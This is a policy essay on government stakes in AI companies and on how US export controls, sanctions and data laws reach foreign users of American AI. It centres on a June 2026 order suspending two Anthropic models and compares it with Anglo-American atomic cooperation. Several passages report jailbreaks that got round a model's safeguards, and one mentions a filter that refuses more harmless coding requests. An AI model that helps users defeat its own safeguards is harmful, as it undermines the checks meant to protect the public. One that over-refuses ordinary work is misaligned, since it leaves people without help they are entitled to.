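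Private ownership can also serve corrupt politicians. Hart and colleagues show that a politician who takes bribes will prefer to sell a state company cheaply to a friend, because the buyer gains a secure asset and can pay a larger bribe for it than a state manager would pay for a job. A politician who wants to reward unions or supporters with jobs will prefer to keep the company public. Which danger is greater depends on the country. A frontier developer has a few thousand highly paid staff, so its jobs are worth far less to a politician than its contracts and influence over the model's output.

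### Owner and regulator at once

The Cato Institute's count of 41 companies with federal stakes includes companies in which the government has sought a stake but not acquired one. Of the 41 deals, 22 had only been announced, 15 had closed and 4 had closed in part. Some of the closed deals gave the government only warrants.

Cato's count excludes stakes in single projects, such as the Pentagon's share of a gallium venture at an Alcoa refinery in Australia, and deals by an overseas investment agency that Congress authorised in 2018 to buy shares. Even so, the total had already reached 34 by the end of September, almost three times the figure at the start of the year.

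The government took on several roles at once in a deal that month with Elmet, a Maine company that makes tungsten parts for missiles. The Pentagon committed $450 million in return for preferred shares and warrants to buy up to 19.9 per cent of the ordinary shares. It can appoint a director, block a change of control and reserve all the output of the projects it funds. It also agreed to buy at least $150 million of tungsten materials.

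Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former head of the Congressional Budget Office who now runs the American Action Forum, asks who gets the contract if the Pentagon owns part of one supplier and a competitor offers a better price. Suppose the part-owned supplier bids $100 million, of which $15 million is profit, and the competitor bids $90 million. With 19.9 per cent of the supplier, the government's share of the profit would be about $3 million, so it would still save $7 million by choosing the competitor. The temptation to favour its own supplier is therefore more political than financial, because a minister who announced the investment will not want the company to fail.

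Congress is now debating whether to give such deals a firmer legal basis. *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes* (Press, 2026) points out that the Pentagon has never stated a legal basis for its stakes and finds the likely justifications weak. *Congress rejected Pentagon office's equity power* (Mueller, 2026) reported in September that Congress had already told the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital that it had no authority to seek equity stakes.

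Section 1051 of the Senate's defence bill for 2027 would give that office the authority until 2037, along with its own account. The office could buy stakes in suppliers of critical minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries. AI developers are not on the list, so the section would not authorise a stake in OpenAI or Nvidia, but it would set a precedent for a law that did.

Holtz-Eakin joined a politically mixed coalition of advocacy groups that asked the armed services committees to drop the section. Cato thinks the section would reward the administration for making deals of doubtful legality. When the Senate committee wrote the bill in June, it instead wanted limits on direct investments, an oversight board and regular briefings, according to Williams (2026) in *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies*. In its own report, the committee admits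 a "high possibility for distorting markets or corruption" and calls for clearer ethics rules.

Cato and the committee both want to restrain officials, but they disagree about whether refusing permission would stop the deals or only leave them without rules. The administration has a record of buying without clear permission, which makes the committee's approach more reasonable than Cato allows. Cato does support section 1053, which would make the Pentagon hand over the unredacted terms of its past investments within 30 days. Congress had still not agreed a final bill a week after the midterm elections, according to Defense Daily's *Industry Groups ‘Urge’ Congress To Block Stock Buyback Restriction*.

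A stake in Nvidia would create a sharper conflict, because the government decides which of its chips the company may sell to China. White House officials say Trump looks for ways to earn taxpayers a return from companies that seek federal support, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump seriously considering US equity stake in Nvidia, report says*. Trump told CNBC on 23 November that he would have "loved" a stake but worried it might expose the government to charges of insider trading. He had reason to worry, since officials know before other investors whether the government will grant a licence.

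The government already has money at stake in those licences through its 25 per cent tariff. If Nvidia sold $22 billion of chips to China at its usual operating margin of 66 per cent, the tariff would bring in $5.5 billion. A 10 per cent stake would add a claim on about $760 million of profit after tax, increasing the government's financial conflict of interest by about a seventh. The effect on the share price could be much larger, and a president would find a rising share price easier to boast about than tariff revenue.

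Trump also personally owns Nvidia shares worth tens of millions of dollars, according to CBS News. The White House says outside institutions manage his investments independently and denies any conflict of interest. A federal stake would leave that problem in place and make his decisions about the company harder to defend.

Supporters of public stakes reply that a government can keep the owner and the regulator apart. The US government's Intel stake is passive, and Norway's fund has no part in licensing the companies it invests in. But a government can help a company it partly owns without voting its shares, by using contracts, permits and export licences, so the separation works only if it covers those decisions too. Open tenders and published reasons for licence decisions would protect competitors better than a promise not to vote.

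### Loss of skilled staff

A government that bought a frontier AI developer would get its computers, contracts and current models, but the most valuable staff could still leave. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and the board took him back within days. Researchers who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021.

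Pay is the most obvious problem. Most US civil servants on the standard scale cannot earn more than about $200,000 a year, while leading AI researchers can earn millions, much of it in shares. A takeover would end the share awards unless the state created a replacement. Sanders's bill would keep the awards but make them far more expensive, because the Treasury would receive as many new shares as the staff did.

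Some staff would object to the work itself. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a protest against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and the company let the contract lapse. Others might not be eligible, because US security clearances normally go only to citizens. MacroPolo, a think tank, estimated from 2022 data that 38 per cent of the top AI researchers at American institutions took their first degree in China, slightly more than took it in the United States, and a secret state project would lose some of them at once.

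These problems depend partly on how state control is designed. An outside organisation has always managed Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, so its scientists are not on the civil-service pay scale. A state owner could use the same arrangement for an AI laboratory and pay market salaries, though voters might object to public employees earning millions. A passive 5 per cent state stake would hardly affect staff. If the company issued new shares to provide it, an employee with $2 million of shares would lose about $100,000.

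Nationalisation could also drive researchers away. If the government took over one developer, its staff could move to a rival. If it took over all of them, anyone who wanted private work on frontier models would have to go abroad, which would help other countries' developers. In China, DeepSeek reportedly held some employees' passports in 2025 to stop them travelling. A government can keep researchers in the country this way, but it cannot make them work as hard or share their best ideas as they would by choice.

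## How a foreign government's authority reaches users of its AI companies

ChatGPT has more than twice as many weekly users as the United States has residents, so most of its users live in other countries. These foreign users cannot vote in American elections, but US government decisions can change which AI models they may use and who can read what they type.

### Dependence and foreign authority

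Dependence is reliance on a supplier that the user cannot replace quickly or cheaply. Suppose a company in Lyon gets €10,000 of value a day from an American developer's newest model, and an older model would give it €9,000. If the newest model is unavailable for 18 days and the company needs one day to switch to the older one, it loses €10,000 on that day and €1,000 on each of the other 17, or €27,000. If its software worked only with the newest model, it would lose €180,000.

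Foreign authority is the legal power of another country's government over the company that supplies an AI system. It poses a separate risk from the supplier's own decisions, which can also disrupt customers. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI replaced the older models in ChatGPT with GPT-5 almost overnight, and it restored one of them to paying users after complaints. A customer can guard against such decisions by keeping a second supplier, but if both suppliers are American, one US order could stop both.

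A hospital that cannot replace its German software supplier is highly dependent but faces little risk from the US government, unless the supplier itself runs on American chips or cloud services.

### Cutting off access and collecting information

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, explains how a government can turn another country's reliance into power. International networks tend to form around a few hubs, because a new member gains most by joining the hub that others already use. A government with legal power over a hub can deny an opponent access to it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. The government can also collect the information that passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate.

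One example is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to get SWIFT's records, copies of which were stored in a data centre in Virginia. In 2012, under American pressure and a new European Union regulation, SWIFT disconnected many Iranian banks, which made it much harder for Iran to collect payment for its oil.

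A government that controls the hub also needs laws and agencies that can use that control. In 2019 Farrell and Newman judged that the United States was far better able to monitor the internet than to cut people off from it, partly because officials had few legal means to make internet companies refuse users.

A bank needs SWIFT because other banks use it, but an AI model works just as well if nobody else does, so its customers can switch individually. AI is concentrated in a few companies mainly because chips and training cost so much. Cutting users off therefore hurts them only if nobody outside the government's reach offers a model nearly as good, and each cut-off gives customers a reason to look for one. The Cairo Review expects US intervention to make open-source models, particularly Chinese ones, more attractive. A government that drives users away also loses the ability to collect their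 data.

### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the US Commerce Department require a licence to export goods, software and technology that could threaten national security. The department can impose this requirement through a general rule or by letter to a single company, as it did with Nvidia over the H20 chip in 2025. A deliberate breach can lead to up to 20 years in prison, so companies seldom risk breaking the rules.

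US export rules can apply within the United States. If a company in California shows controlled source code to an Indian engineer in its own office, the rules treat this as an export to India, which lawyers call a deemed export. The rules normally exempt permanent residents and refugees but still cover many of the foreign specialists who work for American technology companies.

These rules are hard to apply to models used over the internet, because the user sends a question and receives an answer while the model's parameters stay on the developer's servers. For years the Commerce Department's guidance treated online computing as a service, not an export of software. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule to control the parameters of the most powerful closed models, but the Trump administration dropped it that May.

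In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the June 2026 order as the first known use of export powers against a particular frontier model. The firm warns that such a control can also apply to indirect use. If a foreign employee uses a coding tool or sales platform that sends requests to a restricted model in the background, the employer may be breaking the rules without knowing it.

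Courts offer companies and their foreign customers little protection. The 2018 act exempts most of the department's decisions from ordinary judicial review, which leaves a company with constitutional claims. A foreign customer would struggle to bring any case.

US export law also covers some products made abroad. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made in Taiwan may need a US licence if its maker used American software or equipment. An order against chip sales would affect a European developer that trained its own model on such chips, even though an order against Anthropic would not. The rules generally do not cover published software, so Washington would find it hard to recall an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's permission.

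### Sanctions

Unlike export controls, which mostly depend on the product, sanctions depend on who the customer is. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the US president can declare an emergency and forbid Americans to do business with the people, companies or governments he names.

US sanctions can cut people outside the United States off from American companies' services. In February 2025 Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the British prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. The Associated Press reported that May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court itself. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court whom the United States sanctioned later that year, told Le Monde that American companies had closed his accounts.

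Companies often restrict users more than the law requires, because the penalties for doing too little are heavy and customers in a small market bring in little money. In October 2019, Adobe announced that it would shut every account in Venezuela to comply with an order aimed at the country's government. It dropped the plan three weeks later, after obtaining a licence.

A supplier may also obey governments other than its own, so its customers need to know which ones. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara. Neither India nor the United States had ordered the suspension. Microsoft restored the services within days, after Nayara went to court in Delhi.

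### Demands for data

The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires any provider under US jurisdiction to produce data in its possession, custody or control, wherever the data is stored. The act settled a dispute in which Microsoft had refused to comply with a US warrant for emails stored in Dublin and an appeals court had agreed with the company. US authorities can therefore demand French records stored in France if an American company controls them. Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's legal director, told a French Senate inquiry in June 2025 that he could not guarantee that such data would not be passed to US authorities, although he added that no such transfer had happened.

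Investigators using the act still generally need a warrant to read messages, so they must persuade a judge that the messages are likely to contain evidence of a crime. A provider can also ask the court to cancel an order if complying would break the law of a country that has a special agreement under the act. Britain and Australia have such agreements. The EU began negotiating one in 2019 but had not concluded it by 2025. Intelligence agencies have faced looser rules. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, they could collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American providers without a separate warrant for each person.

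AI developers probably count as providers under the CLOUD Act, because it covers companies that store or process data for the public. Their records can be unusually revealing, because employees may give a chatbot company source code or draft contracts that they would never email to a stranger.

A developer cannot hand over data it has deleted, so its retention policy affects how much a government can obtain. Anthropic required customers of Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the purpose was to investigate attempts to get round the model's safeguards. The policy may well have made the model safer, but it also created a month of records that an American court could order the company to produce.

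### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only around 50 organisations could use it, mainly to find and repair software flaws, according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*.

The next day a well-known figure on X claimed to have defeated Fable 5's safeguards (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*). Amazon's researchers had also found a way round them. On Friday 12 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials about the researchers' finding, and Trump agreed that it was a risk, according to PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. Officials also reportedly asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Its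 chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted, according to a Politico report cited by Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 that afternoon. It required a licence for the export, re-export or domestic transfer of the two models and threatened penalties for any breach, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). No foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. The New York Times, quoted by DW, called the order "unusually expansive".

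Anthropic had to comply at once and could not reliably check each user's nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers, including Americans. The US government seems to have lost less access than the public did. *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that officials and company executives said the Pentagon and other agencies were still using Anthropic's most advanced models.

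### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

The government said it was concerned that a jailbreak, a method of getting round a model's safeguards, could give users of Fable 5 the hacking abilities of Mythos 5. Sobhan reports a wider fear that Chinese or Russian military and intelligence agencies would misuse advanced models. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that officials also worried that Mythos had gone to a partner with close links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecoms company.

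The administration denied any connection with the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, made the denial harder to believe by writing on X that events were proving him right to have thrown the company out of his department. It is unclear from public evidence how much the earlier dispute mattered.

Anthropic replied that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the technique was to ask Fable 5 to read a specific codebase and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day. The company doubted that any developer could prevent every jailbreak, and argued that if minor jailbreaks were grounds for a recall, almost all new releases would stop. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set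 out in law.

Anthropic later tested the claim on other models, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that three less capable ones, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight models the company tried could do the same. Kimi is Chinese, so if this is right, the order denied foreigners a capability they could already get from China.

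Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a stake in the result, but it did say that the Amazon technique had drawn out behaviour that Fable 5's filters should have blocked as a precaution. The government has not published its own evidence. Computer Weekly reported that more than 80 cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter asking officials to lift the order.

### How access came back

The restrictions ended in stages, and organisations in the United States got Mythos 5 back first.

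| Period in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | On general sale worldwide | A small group of vetted partners |
| 12 to 26 June | Off for all customers | Off for all customers |
| 26 to 30 June | Off for all customers | More than 100 approved US institutions |
| From 1 July | On general sale worldwide | A set of US organisations, with wider access under discussion |

After the letter of 26 June, a user's employer mattered more to the government than their nationality. Two weeks earlier, the government had shut out everyone with a foreign passport. Now foreign employees of the approved institutions could use Mythos 5, as could Anthropic's own foreign staff, but British and French organisations still had to wait.

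Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. He said his department had worked with the company to ensure "alignment across the US Government" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Sobhan reports that, in a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.

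Anthropic also trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The filter stops more harmless requests too, especially in routine coding, and sends them to the older Opus 4.8. The company promised to give officials more access to important new models before release, assign staff to work with government testers, and provide a share of its computing power. The executive order of 2 June had made such early access voluntary, but Anthropic had just lost its best models for 18 days and had little freedom to refuse.

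These terms affect every foreign customer, though no foreign government signed them. A programmer in Warsaw now gets more refusals because of an agreement between Anthropic and the US government. Anthropic has also agreed to tell the government if it judges his activity malicious, so the agreement that restored access gave the government more information.

### Reactions in Europe and Britain

The US order treated allies and adversaries alike. Thomas Regnier, the European Commission's spokesman for technological sovereignty, said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). But because Anthropic cut off everyone, American customers had no more access than European ones until 26 June.

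The Commission began to assess the effect on European users, according to Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models*. Regnier said the episode was another reason for Europe to strengthen its technological sovereignty. Some European lawmakers spoke of a "kill switch". Thorsten Holz, a security researcher at a Max Planck institute in Germany, defined sovereignty as being able to use critical technology even during a geopolitical conflict, which he said does not require self-sufficiency. European researchers disagreed about whether to build rival models or secure access by contract, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*.

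The UK government under Keir Starmer spent the weekend after the order lobbying the White House for an exemption, but a source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one (Stan, 2026, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*). British users got no special treatment even though the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had helped check Fable 5's safeguards before its launch.

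British ministers avoided direct confrontation. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said access to AI was essential to national security and technological sovereignty, according to a Politico report relayed by the Romanian news channel Antena 3. In the House of Lords, Baroness Kidron asked whether relying on American companies in health, education and security had created a critical vulnerability. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the government, spoke instead about developing technologies "that no one else can do without".

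At the G7 summit in Evian, France, that week, officials from several countries discussed with Lutnick a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. The partners could be countries or companies, according to Republic World's *G7 Leaders Discuss 'Trusted Partners' Access to Cutting-Edge US AI Models*. The scheme would make access more predictable for the countries included, but the US government would still choose them.

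The Trump administration had a programme to promote exports of American AI. Dean Ball, one of the administration's former AI advisers, told Axios that the sudden ban showed that the thinking behind the programme no longer mattered to decision-makers (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). A foreign ministry choosing between American and other suppliers would have reason to agree with him.

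### How much foreign customers lost

One letter from a US government department was enough to cut off customers in every country, including American allies, from Anthropic's best models. The government reportedly owned no shares in Anthropic, but being a private firm gave the company no defence that worked in time.

The damage was still limited, mainly because Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Anthropic's other older models stayed available. Most customers, like the first Lyon company, lost only a little quality each day. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few customers are likely to have built anything that worked only with it. If the order had covered every Claude model, or one that businesses had used for a year, the losses could have been many times larger. There seems to be no public estimate of the losses.

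Anthropic also had strong commercial reasons to get its models back. It had recently filed for its stock-market flotation, after investors valued it at $965 billion in May, and Bove points out that the risk of another shutdown could have hindered the flotation. Customers abroad did not have to bargain with Washington themselves, because Anthropic was doing it for them. But its interests only partly matched theirs. To get the controls lifted, it could make promises about data and future models that some of its foreign customers might not have chosen.

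Foreign users also benefited because American companies lost the same models and had the same reason to complain. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, it could have cut off only foreigners, and American voters and businesses would probably have put less pressure on the White House. Greenberg Traurig now advises companies to work out which of their users are foreign nationals and which systems could call a restricted model. As such checks improve, a government will find it easier to shut out foreigners for months without inconveniencing its own citizens.

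An 18-day episode is weak evidence of what would happen under a long ban, or under an order against one country during a trade dispute. The June argument concerned a technical fault, and a US official told the Financial Times early on that patching it could end the stand-off. A dispute over tariffs or a military base could not be settled with a technical fix. No court ruled on whether export law covers the use of a model over the internet, so a future administration could rely on the June order as a precedent without knowing whether it was lawful. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again.

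On 1 September, Anthropic put Fable 5.1 on general sale and released Mythos 5.1 only to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release, though similar American organisations did. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before public release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

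Some British officials suspected that the US administration had asked Anthropic to exclude the institute. Nobody has confirmed this, and the company declined to comment, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which relays the Financial Times. Anthropic had said only that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access for partners at home and abroad. The Cabinet Office had by then ordered an urgent assessment of what losing the newest models would mean for Britain, but it could not find out whether the company's own caution or a foreign government would be the cause.

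## What nationalisation in one country means for its allies

If the US government owned Anthropic, the Cabinet Office would know who had kept Mythos 5.1 from Britain's testers, but it might find the decision harder to change. Foreign customers of a private American supplier have four incomplete protections: the supplier wants their money, its rivals compete for their business, a court can hold the supplier to a contract, and its commercial aims differ from its government's military ones. A passive 5 per cent government stake would leave these protections largely unchanged, but a full takeover would weaken all of them.

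### What foreign customers would lose

Anthropic made more than a third of its 2025 revenue of nearly $4.6 billion outside the United States, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), which draws on a copy of the company's confidential filing. A company with that much foreign revenue has good reason to fight an order to cut off foreign customers. Anthropic also warns investors in its public prospectus that US controls on chip exports could hold back its expansion abroad, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026).

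Losing foreign sales would hurt a state owner much less. If Anthropic's sales in the second half of 2026 match the first half's $16.3 billion, and about a third are still foreign, its foreign sales for the year will be roughly $11 billion, or about 0.2 per cent of what the US government collects. States that own oil or arms companies do pursue export sales, and the Trump administration has promoted American AI abroad. But a president who wanted to pressure a trading partner could give up $11 billion without much trouble, which Anthropic's managers could not do.

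Competition among American developers does more to hold down prices for foreign customers than to protect their access. When the June 2026 order took away Anthropic's best models, customers could turn to OpenAI, but that same month OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request. If the government took over every developer, foreign customers would lose mainly by paying higher prices. In the earlier example, four companies charged $160 for a subscription that cost $100 a year to provide. If a third of the customers lived abroad and the state became the only seller, it could charge its own voters the $100 cost and foreigners $250, the most profitable price. Three million of the eight million foreign customers would stop buying, and the rest would pay $90 more. Chinese and open-weight models would limit how much a real state seller could charge.

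Even now, contracts give foreign customers little protection against the US government, because supply contracts commonly excuse a company that stops work on a government's orders. They do protect customers against the company's own failures, but after a takeover a customer would often be suing a state, and states have some immunity in court. In the United States, the Tucker Act of 1887 lets people with federal contracts sue for money, but they can rarely force the government to carry out the contract. The government can also escape liability if it broke the contract through a law or order that applied to the general public. Foreigners can bring these claims only if their own country lets Americans sue it.

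Courts in Britain and many other countries will hear a case about a foreign state's commercial dealings, but a customer who wins can normally seize only property that the state uses for trade. In 2012 a fund that held unpaid Argentine bonds persuaded a court in Ghana to detain an Argentine navy training ship, and an international tribunal ordered its release about ten weeks later. A customer's options also depend heavily on the legal form of the takeover. If Anthropic remained a separate company with the state as its shareholder, customers could probably still sue it, just as Equinor's customers can sue that company, which is part-owned by the Norwegian state.

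Commercial and military aims already overlap, since US intelligence reportedly uses Anthropic's models against Chinese networks. But a private company has a reason to resist its own government, because it needs foreign hospitals and banks to trust it with their records. Microsoft, for example, went to court rather than give the US government emails stored in Dublin. If the supplier were state-owned, the agency that wanted the records and the company that held them would have the same owner, so nobody would bring such a case. It would be hard to write a contract that made up for this.

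### Britain and the atomic bomb

Britain has depended on an American state monopoly over a new technology before. Its atomic project, code-named Tube Alloys, began in 1941, a year before the Manhattan Project, according to the International Churchill Society's *80th Anniversary of US-UK Agreement about Development of Nuclear Weapons* (2023). On 19 August 1943, Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt signed a secret agreement in Quebec to combine the two projects.

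The United States was bearing most of the cost, and the terms reflected that. Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943) promised a full exchange of scientific research but left the design and running of large plants to case-by-case arrangements. Neither country could use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. In the fourth clause, Britain gave up any interest in the post-war industrial and commercial benefits beyond what the US president considered "fair and just and in harmony with the economic welfare of the world".

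In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue full collaboration after the war, for commercial as well as military purposes, unless both countries decided to end it. Someone misfiled the American copy, so the secretary of war did not learn of the promise until Britain supplied its own copy after the war. Fandom's *Quebec Agreement* quotes this account from the memoirs of Kenneth Nichols, a senior officer on the Manhattan Project.

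Cooperation broke down before Congress passed any law. Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum from the early 1950s, describes the dispute. In November 1945 President Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers signed a paper calling for "full and effective cooperation". Britain then decided to build reactors to make plutonium and asked for American help. Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science and that he had never meant to promise plant designs. Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, argued that Britain had voluntarily given up its wartime work and earned the information. American officials also worried about putting plutonium reactors in a country so exposed to attack.

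In 1946 Congress passed the *Atomic Energy Act*, usually called the McMahon Act, which made the US government the sole owner of bomb fuel and of almost all the plants that could produce it. The new Atomic Energy Commission could not supply that fuel to any foreign government, or exchange information about industrial uses with other nations until Congress was satisfied with international safeguards. Anyone who passed on secret data to give a foreign nation an advantage could face 20 years in prison, even if the nation was an ally. Under the Act, atomic energy was meant to raise living standards and promote world peace, subject to the "paramount objective" of defence.

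The Act allowed international agreements to override it if the Senate had approved them as treaties or Congress approved them later. The Quebec Agreement met neither condition, because Roosevelt had kept it secret. According to *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, McMahon told Churchill in 1952, "If we had seen this Agreement, there would have been no McMahon Act". McMahon may have said this partly out of politeness, since Churchill had signed the agreement.

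Britain's best bargaining chip was uranium. From July 1946 Britain and the United States split new ore equally, and Britain piled up far more than it needed while the American programme ran short. Under a new deal in January 1948, the United States got most of the ore and Britain got an exchange of information in nine areas, which by Arneson's account the Americans applied more restrictively than Britain wanted. The deal also replaced the Quebec Agreement, which freed Britain from the fourth clause but ended its right to be asked before the United States used the bomb.

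By then Britain had decided to build its own bomb, and it tested one in October 1952. Congress loosened the law slightly with *Public Law 235* (1951), which allowed some secret data to go to other nations if the president approved. Close cooperation resumed only in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite and Britain tested a hydrogen bomb. The US Code's *Policy of Commission* still forbids exchanges of secret nuclear data with other countries unless the law specifically authorises them.

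### Where the comparison with AI holds

An ally that helps develop AI cannot count on a US president's promise to share it, because Congress may not know of the promise or feel bound by it. An ally can use a scarce input to bargain, as Britain did with uranium, but only while the other side needs it. The Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, gives the Netherlands a similar advantage today.

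The history of nuclear power also fits the idea that a private seller helps foreign customers. A 1954 law let American companies own reactors, and by the early 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse were building power stations in Italy. The companies still needed their government's permission, but they now had a commercial reason to seek it.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. In 1946 atomic energy was used mainly for weapons and had hardly any civilian customers, whereas AI companies already sell to people in most countries. A law as strict as the McMahon Act would destroy a large export business, so Congress would probably be slower to pass it. Foreign customers could also turn to open-weight models, and Britain had no equivalent in 1946.

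In one way, though, AI customers are worse placed than Britain was. British scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, including William Penney, who led the design of the British bomb, brought home what they had learned there. A company in Manchester that uses Claude over the internet learns nothing that would help it build a replacement, and Claude's owner can switch the service off in an afternoon.

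### Who is left out of a national AI dividend

Foreign customers would help to pay for an American AI dividend that they could not collect. Nearly 80 per cent of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States in September 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025). Foreign customers account for only a little over a third of Anthropic's revenue. The revenue share is a better guide to who pays, because most of the company's income comes from customers who pay according to how much they use the models.

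Anthropic's operating losses exceeded $8 billion in 2025, and it has no profits to share yet, so a public fund's wealth would come from the value of its shares. That value depends partly on expected foreign sales. If a third of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation comes from those sales, they would account for $250 billion of a 50 per cent US stake. This is about $730 for each US resident, and residents of other countries would receive none of it.

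When AI companies are privately owned, their profits go to shareholders, who can be foreigners. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* argues that a US takeover would exclude the 95.8 per cent of people who live elsewhere. It compares the two systems by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Share ownership worldwide is very unequal, with a coefficient of perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. A takeover that gave every American an equal stake and everyone else nothing would be more unequal still, at about 0.96.

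The comparison is arithmetically fair, but it doesn't show who gains. A takeover would give a dividend to poor Americans, who cannot afford many shares now, but nothing to poor Kenyans, who already get next to nothing from the stock market. The paper accepts that people in poorer countries would have little influence under its own model, and suggests that governments and charities could buy shares for them. The main losers from a takeover would be foreign pension funds, wealthy individuals and states such as Saudi Arabia. US law would entitle them to compensation, but they would lose any later gains.

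### A shared company on the Intelsat model

The United States could own AI jointly with other countries instead of nationalising it alone. In 1964 it set up Intelsat, a jointly owned communications satellite organisation, with European nations, Canada, Japan and Australia. Intelsat put satellites over every inhabited region within five years, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Members put in capital, paid for their use of the satellites and received a return. Will MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, adapts the design to AGI in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026).

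| | Intelsat in 1964 | MacAskill's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| US votes | 60.1% at first, and never below 50.5% | 52% |
| Important decisions | The US plus members with another 12.5% of votes, falling to 8.5% for some decisions after 60 days | Two-thirds of votes and two-thirds of the founding countries |
| Benefits for members | Satellite service, a return on capital and free use of inventions | A return on capital, with data centres and parts of the encrypted model spread among the founders |
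| Offer to other countries | They could join later | Cheap restricted access, trade and some free shares if they stop training frontier models |

The founders of MacAskill's proposed project would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would need the support of at least five of the other eight for decisions such as releasing a model, but could outvote all eight combined on most other matters. Every founder could shut down the project's data centres, half of which would be in the United States, to stop the Americans from seizing the project.

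All countries, including the project's members, would share 10 per cent of the equity, half of it divided equally between countries and half by population. If the project were worth $2.75 trillion, the combined value of OpenAI and Anthropic, the half divided by population would come to about $17 for each person in the world. The other half would give each of 190 countries about $720 million, which is about $3 per person in Nigeria and $1,900 per person in Iceland. The sums would be larger if AGI were worth far more than today's companies, as MacAskill expects.

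The United States agreed to share satellites partly because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union in poorer countries, and a purely American system would have spoiled that. It also knew its dominance would not last, and accepted that members would renegotiate the terms. From 1973 it could hold no more than 40 per cent of the votes. MacAskill thinks the United States might share AI to spread the cost, secure its chip supply and recruit foreign researchers. Allies could press harder than they did in the 1960s, when Europe considered building a rival satellite system but found that Europeans lacked the technology.

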